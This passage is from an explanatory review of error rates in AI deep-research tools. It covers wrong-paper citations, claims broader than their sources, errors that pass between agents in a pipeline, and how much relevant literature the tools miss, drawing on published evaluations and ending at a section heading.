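A report can also cite the wrong paper for a claim when the right one is elsewhere in its source list. To detect this, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) compares every statement with every listed source. It builds two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the support grid marks the sources that GPT-5 judged to support it.

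Their "citation accuracy", which is the same as citation precision, is the number of ticks that appear in both grids divided by the number in the citation grid. Dividing instead by the number in the support grid gives "citation thoroughness", the share of all available support that the answer cites. A relevant statement is unsupported if its row in the support grid is empty.

Suppose paper C in the caffeine paragraph also found that regular drinkers benefit less, and there are no other uncited matches. Citation precision is still 3/5. Thoroughness is 3/4, because the paragraph uses three of the four supporting links. Only the claim about people over 70 is unsupported, so the unsupported share is 25%, although citation recall is still 50%. Readers who follow the citations may therefore not find the evidence, even when the unsupported share is low.

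The team put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and published results as of August 27, 2025. These are the figures for the main deep-research modes:

| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
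| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The low end may come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Ordinary AI search was somewhat less accurate, at 68.3% for You.com, 65.8% for Bing, 49.0% for Perplexity and 39.8% for GPT-4.5.

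The figures for unsupported statements deserve less confidence. For GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 with ordinary web search and You.com's ARI agent, the shares of unsupported and relevant statements add up to exactly 100%. The two shares are measured separately, so three such matches suggest a mistake in the table. Perplexity's unsupported share of 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%, unless most of its accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 considered irrelevant. GPT-5's support judgements correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 test items, which is only moderate agreement.

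The one-sidedness results point to a problem that checking individual claims can't detect. They come from 168 debate questions, many of which lean one way, such as a question asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer counts as one-sided if it has no statements for the position or none against it. But a question that asks why something is true is already asking for one side, and scientists' questions are usually more neutral, so these rates are probably too high for typical literature questions.

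A long source list is also weak evidence that an answer's claims are supported. You.com's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but did not cite 66% of them in the text.

### Real papers with the wrong content

The tests described so far used questions on general topics. In biomedicine, Jeong examined 4,649 citations to real records by the open-weight models GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 to see whether each record supported the claim. GLM-5.1 judged this from the record's title and abstract. It found full support for 37.4% of the citations, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%, which Jeong calls wrong-paper citations.

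DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest wrong-paper rate (13.1%), followed by Qwen3.6 (20.2%). GLM-5.1's rate was 56.7%, but it supplied only 97 of the citations. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a second judge, ranked the models in the same order but put the overall rate at 10.6%. People without medical expertise who checked a sample also flagged fewer citations than the main judge.

In a sample of 149 citations judged on the full text, 16.1% were wrong. This rate was no lower than when the judge saw only the abstract, even though abstracts omit many details. Jeong also found no detectable link between wrong-paper citations and how well the rest of the answer was grounded in evidence, so a careful-looking answer gives little assurance about any particular citation.

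A tool can cite the right paper and still report its contents incorrectly. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which deep-research agents collected calcium-binding data from older papers. Agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral 3.5, and the literature-search agent Edison QA3, invented no citations, but the data they extracted often differed from the expert-curated values. Averaged over seven types of data, Opus 4.8 was right 39.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 37.1% and Edison QA3 34.6%. Exact data are harder to report correctly than a general finding, so a reader who needs a number from a synthesis has more reason to be wary.

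Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness when they gave the tools every paper in advance. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, they started from a published review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They gave all 102 PDFs to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) and asked for one database entry per article, with a supporting quotation.

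All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. But the tools were poor at judging how an article used the term. According to the published review, 84 of the articles mention the plume only in passing. Codex classified 79% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Someone relying on these entries would greatly overestimate how much research had examined the plume, and checking the quotations would not reveal the error.

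### Claims broader than their sources

Many of the errors make a claim stronger than it is in the source. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, as when "the drug lowered blood pressure in these patients" becomes "the drug lowers blood pressure". Most of the ten models they tested overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were between 26% and 73%.

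The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human authors. The difference in probability is smaller. For example, if 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, about 35% of AI summaries would, which is 3.5 times as many. The models tested are now old, but newer ones make similar errors.

Singha Roy and colleagues call the problem smoothing. A conclusion is smoothed if it is drawn from several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their program extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches them for exceptions and contrary results. A language model then weighs both sets of evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more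 means the conclusion is materially misleading.

On one of their four benchmarks, 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% of those by GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 3. The rates were 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 55% for the open research agent QUEST, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, 61% for the open agent DR Tulu and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. (Some of the agents seldom opened the pages they cited, which is one way such errors arise.)

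Smoothing took a few recurring forms. One report combined three techniques that each reduce the computation needed and concluded that together they would keep a very large model fast, although no source had tested the combination. Another stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a machine learning problem, but according to its sources, the method only reduces the problem. Smoothing was more pronounced when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because such a question pushes the model to choose one.

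This method may be too strict, because an agent that looks for exceptions will usually find some. Two people independently scored 73 of the claims. One of them gave a 3 or higher to 62% of the claims that the program scored 3 or higher. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, but the differences between systems are large enough to take seriously.

The newest models overstate what papers cover when a researcher asks whether somebody has already studied a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) put 40 such questions to GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the search excluded, so the correct answer was that nobody had studied them. One question was whether a model can predict, from a handful of people's past decisions, which personal information they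 will share. GPT-6 Sol began its reply by calling the question substantially studied, and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with far more data on each user.

The six models' answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question completely or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. An independent grader, GPT-6 Astra, marked 34 of these claims wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. So in most cases, the model could detect the overstatement it had made in its answer. Nearly all the questions concern machine learning, and no human expert graded the papers.

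In the Spanish plume study, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the same three tools to write a synthesis of the 102 articles, and two specialists scored the results without knowing which tool had written each one. Average accuracy scores were between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5, so the specialists considered the syntheses largely correct. Most of the automatic tests gave less favorable results. Having every article in full probably helped the tools in this study.

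But both specialists objected to overconfidence in the sections on where the literature agrees. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", even though the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, whereas the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a citation check would find that a real source supports the sentence.

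Because summaries tend to drop the limits on a finding, a reader who can't open the sources can read claims more narrowly, taking "improves survival" to mean "improved survival in at least one group of patients". This doesn't help when the summary cites the wrong paper, which may have nothing to do with the claim.

### How human authors compare

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated the rate of these quotation errors at 25.4%, split about evenly between major and minor ones. The lowest rate in any of the studies was 6.7%. An update by the same authors, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and 32,000 quotations.

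The 25.4% may be too high, because many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although an article can cite one reference several times. Suppose an article cites 10 references a total of 20 times and makes three errors. Dividing by references gives 30%, but only 15% of the citations contain an error. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* recalculated the rate using quotations as the denominator and one definition of error throughout, and found 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%).

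Comparing this with Jeong's 15.9% doesn't show that AI tools cite about as well as people. Jeong's figure leaves out partial support, while studies of human authors count minor errors as errors. Reviewers and editors could also catch human authors' mistakes before publication, whereas the AI answers had no such review. A fair comparison needs people and tools to do the same task under the same grading.

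OpenScholar's developers built a benchmark called ScholarQABench and compared the tool's answers with answers written by experts. UW-Madison Data Science's summary of the work, *OpenScholar*, reports that the tool's citations were about as accurate as the experts' and that 16 experts with PhD-level training took part in the human evaluation. Nature Asia reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' in about 50% to 70% of cases. The tool writes from passages it has just retrieved, which may explain part of its advantage over agents that browse the web.

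The developers ran this evaluation themselves. Matching experts on citations also doesn't show that a tool matches them at preserving the scope of findings, and Peters and Chin-Yee found AI summaries clearly worse at that. UW-Madison Data Science also reports that GPT-4o fabricates 78% to 90% of its citations. That figure still circulates, but GPT-4o is an old model, and tools that search for sources now cite real papers far more often.

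### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Averaging these results would not give a meaningful single error rate, because the researchers counted different units and used different criteria for failure.

| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | One citation for one sentence | The page contradicts the facts or omits them, or the judge is uncertain | A language model |
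| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One citation for one statement | The source does not support the statement | GPT-5 |
| Jeong | One citation to a real record | The abstract does not support the claim even partly | GLM-5.1, then Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | One main conclusion | The conclusion materially overstates the evidence in all the cited documents | A language model |
| Zyskind | One claim that a paper answers or nearly answers a question | The paper differs from the question in several core parts | GPT-6 Astra |
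| Jergas and Baethge | One quotation or reference in a published article | The reference does not support the author's claim | Human readers |

Whether partial support counts can affect measured citation precision more than the choice of model does. Jeong's data would give a precision of 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too. That gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst proprietary models in Onweller and colleagues' test.

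The rate of support also depends on whether a study scores single statements or whole responses. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. In the same study, 50% to 90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with five statements has only a 17% chance of being fully supported. Even a good tool will therefore almost never produce a long report in which every statement is supported.

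Some error rates are calculated only from cases where errors are more likely. Zyskind found errors in 34 of 43 claims (79%), but these were all claims in which a model said that a paper came very close to the question. Another part of the study used constructed questions and covered all the cited papers that differed from the question in several core parts. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 described only 18% to 24% of these papers as near matches.

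A reader can instead look for the test closest to their own tool, subject and purpose, and treat the result as a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a claim is wrong. Even a wide range for *p* can be enough to decide whether to check. Suppose that finding the relevant passage in a paper takes ten minutes and exposes 80% of errors. If *p* is 15%, about the rate of wrong-paper citations in Jeong's test, the check is worthwhile when an undetected error would waste more than about 83 minutes. If *p* is 50%, closer to the share of citations without factual support in Onweller and colleagues' test, the threshold is 25 minutes. A false claim in a manuscript will usually waste more of its author's time than that, so checking is usually worthwhile at either rate.

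## Where do errors enter between search and report?

Many unsupported claims enter after the search, when language models summarize the search results in notes and then write a report from those notes. In many deep-research tools, separate agents do these jobs, each a language model with its own instructions and inputs. The agent that writes the report may never open the papers it cites.

### One claim's route through the tool

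Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined the three open-source tools that topped a public leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. As an invented example of how AI-Q works, suppose a user asks whether standing desks help with back pain, and the best evidence is a trial of 84 office workers who already had back pain. After 12 weeks, those with standing desks scored 1.2 points lower on a ten-point pain scale than those without, but a year later the difference had disappeared.

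A planner drafts an outline of the report and criteria for judging it. If the outline omits long-term effects, the tool may never search for them.

A search service then returns three pages per query. It supplies extracts from each page and writes a short answer that covers all three. If the extracts stop before the one-year result, that result won't reach the later agents.

A researcher agent reads the extracts and answers, then writes a note of about a page with numbered citations. At this step, the agent can shorten "office workers with back pain" to "office workers".

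The orchestrator, which assigns the work and writes the report, receives the plan, the notes with extracts attached, and a list of source titles and addresses. It merges several notes into each section and decides which citations to keep. The user may then read "Standing desks reduce back pain" with a citation to a real trial but no mention of the trial's limits.

MS-Agent summarises each page separately, using at most its first 50,000 characters. A reporter agent then drafts the chapters, and the orchestrator edits them.

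### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Comparing a report with its sources can show that a claim lacks support but not which agent is responsible. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent received, so an agent that accurately repeats a false note passes. For every sentence that needs a citation, a language model (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

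1. Find all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If together they don't support all of it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. Set aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *reliance on uncited input*.
3. Look for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, it is an *uncited output*.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the sentence has *insufficient citations*. Otherwise it passes.

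The test stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets one label. Human annotators labelled 50 AI-Q sentences independently, and the program agreed with them on 76%. The error counts below are therefore approximate.

To see what each error looks like to a reader, suppose the researcher's note on standing desks contains three statements: desks reduce back pain (Paper A), they don't affect productivity (Paper B), and a third of users give up within a year (no citation).

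| Error | Sentence in the report | What the reader finds in the cited source | What the note would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Standing desks reduce back pain and sick leave (A). | Nothing about sick leave | Nothing about sick leave |
| Reliance on uncited input | Standing desks reduce back pain, but a third of users give up within a year (A). | Nothing about giving up | The claim, without a source |
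| Uncited output | Standing desks do not affect productivity. | No source to open | The claim, with Paper B as its source |
| Insufficient citations | Standing desks reduce back pain without affecting productivity (A). | Nothing about productivity | The claim, with Paper B as its source |

In three of the four cases, the reader opens Paper A and finds that it lacks part of the claim. The reader can then see that the citation is faulty, but not whether the tool made that part up or took it from another paper. A failed citation check therefore doesn't prove that a claim is false.

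Hirsch and colleagues describe an AI-Q report on how long central banks hold different parts of their reserves. The report cited one document for the figures, but in the researcher's note they came from a different document, published by the World Bank. A claim labeled a hallucination can still be true, because the label only means that the claim wasn't in the agent's inputs. In another of their examples, a report on food demand in Japan, the orchestrator added points that were missing from its inputs, but the paper it cited does discuss some of them.

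Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how common such misattribution is in five commercial tools and one open-source tool. When a cited source didn't support a claim, they searched everything else the tool had retrieved. For OpenAI's tool, 14.6% of all claims had no support in any retrieved document, and another 7.5% had support in a document other than the one cited. The figures were 11.0% and 11.0% for Google's tool, and 10.6% and 21.4% for the open-source tool from Salesforce. So for these three tools, between a third and two-thirds of the claims that failed the check against their cited source were supported by another document the tool had found. The error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team picked questions that tend to cause hallucinations. The counts also include claims made during the research as well as in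 the report. Still, a reader who finds that a cited source doesn't support a claim should look through the rest of the reference list before deleting the claim.

### Which agents make the errors

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three tools on 20 questions and tested between 110 and 200 outputs from each type of agent. The table shows the share of outputs with an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
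|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Plan | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents make errors much more often when they combine several documents than when they work on one, where error rates are low. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise single pages, but TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open-weight model throughout, makes errors about 16 times as often. Nobody has run the same model on both single-document and multi-document summaries within one tool.

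The team also traced the errors in the finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. MS-Agent's errors came almost equally from the orchestrator and the reporter, and only about 11% were hallucinations. Some of its citations pointed to the tool's internal notes, which users can't look up. In TrajectoryKit, every error arose at the orchestrator and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that doesn't contain it.

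AI-Q's researcher gets 71% of its sentences wrong but accounts for only 15% of the errors in the reports, partly because much of what it writes never reaches them. The tracing method also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, which lowers the researcher's share. If the orchestrator drops the citation from a claim that the researcher invented, only the orchestrator's error counts. Attributing 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator therefore probably understates how much goes wrong earlier.

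A failed check means different things in different tools. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, where strong models write the final text, it more often means a bad citation than an invented claim. In TrajectoryKit, it nearly always means an invented claim. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains this difference better than the design of the tool, but they didn't test that by swapping models.

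*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,790 runs of two other agent frameworks. Annotators marked 2.9% of the search steps as errors, compared with 60.5% of the steps in which the agent settled on an answer and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the answer up. The tasks were mostly puzzles with short answers, so the percentages may not carry over to literature reports. The annotators also didn't count a failed search as an error in itself, so the agents may have missed relevant material despite the low figure for search.

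### How later agents hide earlier errors

An early error can become harder to notice with each rewrite. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarised several articles about the US Space Force and added a commitment to share tracking data with civilian users, which none of the articles contained. The researcher agent repeated the commitment and attached the articles' URLs. The orchestrator then condensed it into a sentence about planned "shared" databases, with citations to real news stories. Both agents passed the test because each was faithful to its inputs.

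In another run, the researcher invented a scheduling feature for a Google cloud service and commands for using it. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about "managed capabilities" and kept the link to Google's documentation. A reader could have quickly disproved the commands, but the vague version is much harder to refute.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a chain of four agents that analysed company accounts. GPT-4o, judging by plausibility alone, flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final text. The largest drop in detection came at the first handoff, when the second agent used the wrong numbers to calculate growth rates and ratios.

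When a program compared the numbers with the correct values after every handoff and passed on corrections, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when there was a single check at the end. Early correction clearly helps, but this comparison exaggerates the value of early checking because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. In a separate test, a similar program with access to the correct values still detected 67.1% of the errors in the final text.

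### Giving the writer more of the source

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding information without citations. The other removed the researchers' notes and left only the extracts attached to them.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6% | 91.0% |
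| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

Report quality hardly changed. The standard errors are between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the gains of about 5 points in recall could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using extracts is more convincing but not conclusive.

The new instruction also changed the mix of errors. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%, and the other two kinds of citation error together rose from about 22% to 47%. These are shares of all errors, and the total probably fell, so the number of hallucinations may not have risen. But a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to spot, because a wrong citation is less obvious than a missing one.

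Replacing notes with extracts removes one round of paraphrase. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) supports this approach with evidence from a different setting, where agents work out the rules of artificial worlds and pass on what they learn. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record.

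The amount of source text the model sees when writing also matters. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 questions, each based on the title and abstract of a recent paper. It worked either from papers its own search had found or from papers cited in the recent paper. Chaganti varied how much of each paper the model saw, from the first 400 characters to the first 1,500.

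With the longer excerpts, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58% for the papers the search had found, and from 37% to 58% for the authors' own references. Most of the gain came from lengthening the excerpts from 400 to 800 characters. Scores from a second automatic judge rose similarly. Once the excerpts were long enough, having the right papers made little difference to faithfulness.

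The search found about 43% of the works that the human authors had cited, and the model cited over 90% of those, so nearly all the missing papers were lost before the model began to write. Longer excerpts did not help it cite more of the relevant papers. When the system dropped or rewrote weakly supported claims after writing, or changed their citations, faithfulness rose from 44% to between 66% and 69%, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 39% to between 27% and 30%.

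The study covers one small model, and 1,500 characters is about 250 words, roughly the length of an abstract. Chaganti can't separate the benefit of more text from the benefit of reading past the opening lines. Even with the longest excerpts, 42% of the cited claims lacked support, so short excerpts can't be the only cause. The result is compatible with Onweller and colleagues' finding that support fell in longer searches, because a longer search adds sources, whereas Chaganti showed the model more of each source.

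### Records that would locate an error

To find where a claim went wrong, an outsider needs the report, its sources, every intermediate text, and a record of which texts went into which. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a program that uses these to check a claim against the material that fed directly into the final text, then against the material behind that, and so on back to the sources. The error probably entered at the last stage in this backward trace where the claim still had support.

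For a tool like AI-Q, that means keeping:

- the extracts and summaries that the search returned, with the address of each page
- the researchers' notes, with their citations
- everything the orchestrator received when it wrote the report
- links from each sentence to the notes behind it, and from each note to its extracts.

With these records, a reader of the report who can't find the productivity claim in Paper A could check the note and see that it came from Paper B. If the claim wasn't in the note, the orchestrator would be responsible. If it was in the note but not in the extracts, the researcher would be responsible. If it was in an extract, the reader could judge the quoted passage even without access to the paper.

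The format of the notes can also make errors easier to spot. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research tool that stores each finding in fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question it answers. Another field records whether the tool read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. A reader could use that field to spot a detailed claim about methods that rests on an abstract alone.

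Commercial tools show only part of this material. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the research steps from what the tools displayed in a web browser, and Grok displayed no planning steps.

Full records can also take a long time to read. The seven experts who annotated the 2,790 runs for Wang and colleagues each spent more than 300 hours on the work, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run, even with language models suggesting likely errors. Automatic auditors that received the whole record of a run identified the first error in at most about 24% of cases. A reader who doubts one sentence has an easier task, because they only need to trace that claim.

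## How much relevant literature is left out, and which kinds?

Omission is the hardest error to see in a synthesis. With complete records, a reader can trace every claim to its source, but no citation leads to a paper that was left out. If only 8 of 20 trials of a supplement found a benefit, a synthesis that accurately describes just those 8 will pass every citation check. In published tests, the average share of relevant studies that AI tools missed ranged from 5% to more than 80%, and much of that variation comes from how many papers each tool returned.

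Besides its sensitivity (the share of all relevant studies that it finds), a search has a precision:

search precision = relevant studies found / all results returned

If 50 relevant studies exist and a search returns 200 results that include 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 20%. A search could reach 100% sensitivity by returning the whole database, so neither figure means much without the other. (Search precision is not the same as citation precision.)

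The sensitivity a reader needs depends on the question. Someone who wants the main ideas of a field may do well enough with 40%, but a scientist who wants to know whether anybody has already run an experiment needs more. If only one paper reports the experiment, a tool with 40% sensitivity will miss it 60% of the time. If three papers report it, and the tool has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it will miss all three about 22% of the time.

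### Elicit against four published reviews

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the research assistant Elicit on the questions of four published reviews. In February and March 2025, they turned each question into a query. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them against criteria they had matched to the review's own. When Elicit included a paper that the review lacked, Lau and Golder asked the review's authors whether it was eligible.

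Elicit's mean sensitivity was 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches.

| Review | Eligible studies | In the original review | Included by Elicit | Never found by Elicit | Found but screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 56 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 | 13 | 27 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 | 16 | 21 | 8 |

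Elicit never found 91 of the 206 eligible studies. Semantic Scholar, the index it searches, listed 76 of them, and 51 of those were open access, so gaps in the index and paywalls explain only a minority of the misses. In the other cases, Elicit ranked the paper too low. It found another 34 eligible studies but rejected them, often because it could not confirm a criterion such as the participants' ages or whether the study took place in the UK. It rejected one study that met every criterion because the study scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8.

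Elicit's mean precision was 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. This comparison is biased in Elicit's favor, because Lau and Golder calculated Elicit's precision after screening and the original searches' precision before screening. Each set of 500 candidates contained between 24 and 40 known eligible studies, so Elicit's precision before screening was about 6%, slightly lower than that of the original searches. Elicit's advantage was speed, since it produced a screened list of 30 to 78 papers, about two-fifths of them eligible, with little human work.

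Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, at least six of which were not in the main databases they had searched. The 94.5% figure leaves out any eligible studies that both searches missed, so it is probably too high.

An earlier comparison was less favourable to Elicit. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Meliante, Coco and colleagues (2025) entered the topics of four glaucoma reviews as short keyword phrases. Elicit found 15 of 30, 2 of 32, 6 of 14 and 3 of 30 of the studies included in those reviews, or 25% overall. The paper appeared in September 2025, but the searches date from February 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

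### What newer tools find

In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three recent chatbots with web search on 20 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical treatments with published lists of included and excluded studies. In July 2026, they asked each chatbot 12 times per review to find and list primary studies on the review's question. Mean sensitivity, the share of relevant studies found, was 39.2%.

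| Chatbot | Studies per answer | Search sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 63.1% |
| Claude (Sonnet 5) | 12.3 | 37.0% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 3.9 | 17.3% |

The reviews included 22 studies on average, so an answer that names four cannot cover most of them. The prompts didn't ask for every study, and Liu, Jin and colleagues used the ordinary chat modes, not deep research. The low figures therefore partly reflect brief answers to an open request. Sensitivity was 42.8% when the user claimed to be an evidence-synthesis researcher, compared with 36.1% for a patient. Even combined, the 720 answers cited only 74.2% of the included studies.

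The chatbots may also have drawn on earlier Cochrane reviews, which list many of the same studies. Of Claude's 240 answers, 66 mentioned a Cochrane review even though the prompt ruled out secondary sources. A chatbot has no such list to draw on when a topic has no systematic review.

Deep-research tools don't necessarily do better. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents, and the best found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on the same topics. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%, but the newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

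The most favourable result comes from staff at Elicit itself and the drug company Pfizer. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reported a mean search sensitivity of 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews, with full sensitivity for most of them. The team counted only studies with a DOI, which probably excluded some of the hardest to find, such as old papers and unpublished trials. It used the titles of finished reviews as queries, which may be more precise than the questions people ask at the start of a project. The abstract doesn't report how many results each search returned.

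In 2025, Elicit screened 500 papers per question. In a May 2026 product announcement, Elicit gave the new limit as 40,000. A rise in sensitivity from about 40% to 95% is plausible if the tool now considers many times more papers, and the underlying models have improved as well.

Screening can still lose relevant papers that the search finds. Tang and colleagues report that Elicit kept 96.9% of eligible papers when screening abstracts and 99.5% when screening full texts. If these losses are independent, about 92% of the relevant studies survive the search and both rounds of screening. Other products may lose far more. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* compared ten commercial platforms with three human-led reviews and found that the platforms kept between 46% and 100% of the relevant papers when screening titles and abstracts.

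### Citation links and very long lists

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) shows that sensitivity depends strongly on the length of the candidate list. The study tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. Its system reads each paper, writes keyword queries, and sends them to three scholarly indexes. It then adds the works cited by the papers it has found, the works those cite, and so on, and ranks everything by relevance. Keyword search alone never exceeded 20% sensitivity, even with about 100,000 candidates, but adding citation links raised it above 80%.

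Recall of the human references passed 80% only at about 10,000 candidates. The best ranking method put 22.2% of these references in its first 100 results and 51.9% in its first 1,000. The papers averaged 37 references each, so a reader who went through 1,000 results would find about 19 of them. The full 10,000 would contain about 30, a precision of 0.3%.

No synthesis can cite 10,000 papers, so what the reader sees depends on the ranking. The system also started from a finished manuscript, which describes its subject in far more detail than a typical question does. A tool that follows citation links will probably find more papers than one that doesn't, but a claim of 80% or 95% sensitivity applies to the pool of candidate papers, and the reader needs to know how much of that pool reaches the report.

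### Human reference lists as a standard

Sahu and colleagues also asked whether a human reference list is the right target. They had a language model (GPT-OSS-120B) rate how relevant each work was to the citing paper's topic. It rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the works in equally long lists from the two best ranking methods.

People have good reasons to cite some off-topic works, such as the paper that introduced a standard training method or software library. The judge would also underrate some relevant works, because it was given only their titles and abstracts. The ranking methods used the same information, which gives their choices an advantage with this judge, and Sahu and colleagues had not yet compared its ratings with human ratings. Personal connections play a smaller part. Authors cited themselves or a co-author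 in only 5.1% of their citations, compared with about 2% for the best ranking methods, and the judge rated these citations no less relevant than the rest.

Sensitivity measured against a paper's reference list can understate how much relevant literature a tool finds, because some references are off topic. Suppose a paper has 100 references, 51 of them on topic. A tool that finds 46 of the on-topic works and 4 of the others has a sensitivity of 50% against the full list, but 90% against the works that a reader of a synthesis would want. The figure can also overstate coverage. Authors overlook relevant papers, so a tool could find everything on their list and still miss much of the literature.

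A Cochrane review's list of included studies is a better standard because the reviewers search several databases and apply written criteria. The *TaxoBench* result of 21% is therefore weaker evidence of omission than the 39% from Liu, Jin and colleagues. But Cochrane reviews cover narrow questions about treatments, and nobody has an equally good standard for a broad question such as what causes a disease.

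### Large trials, famous papers and free papers

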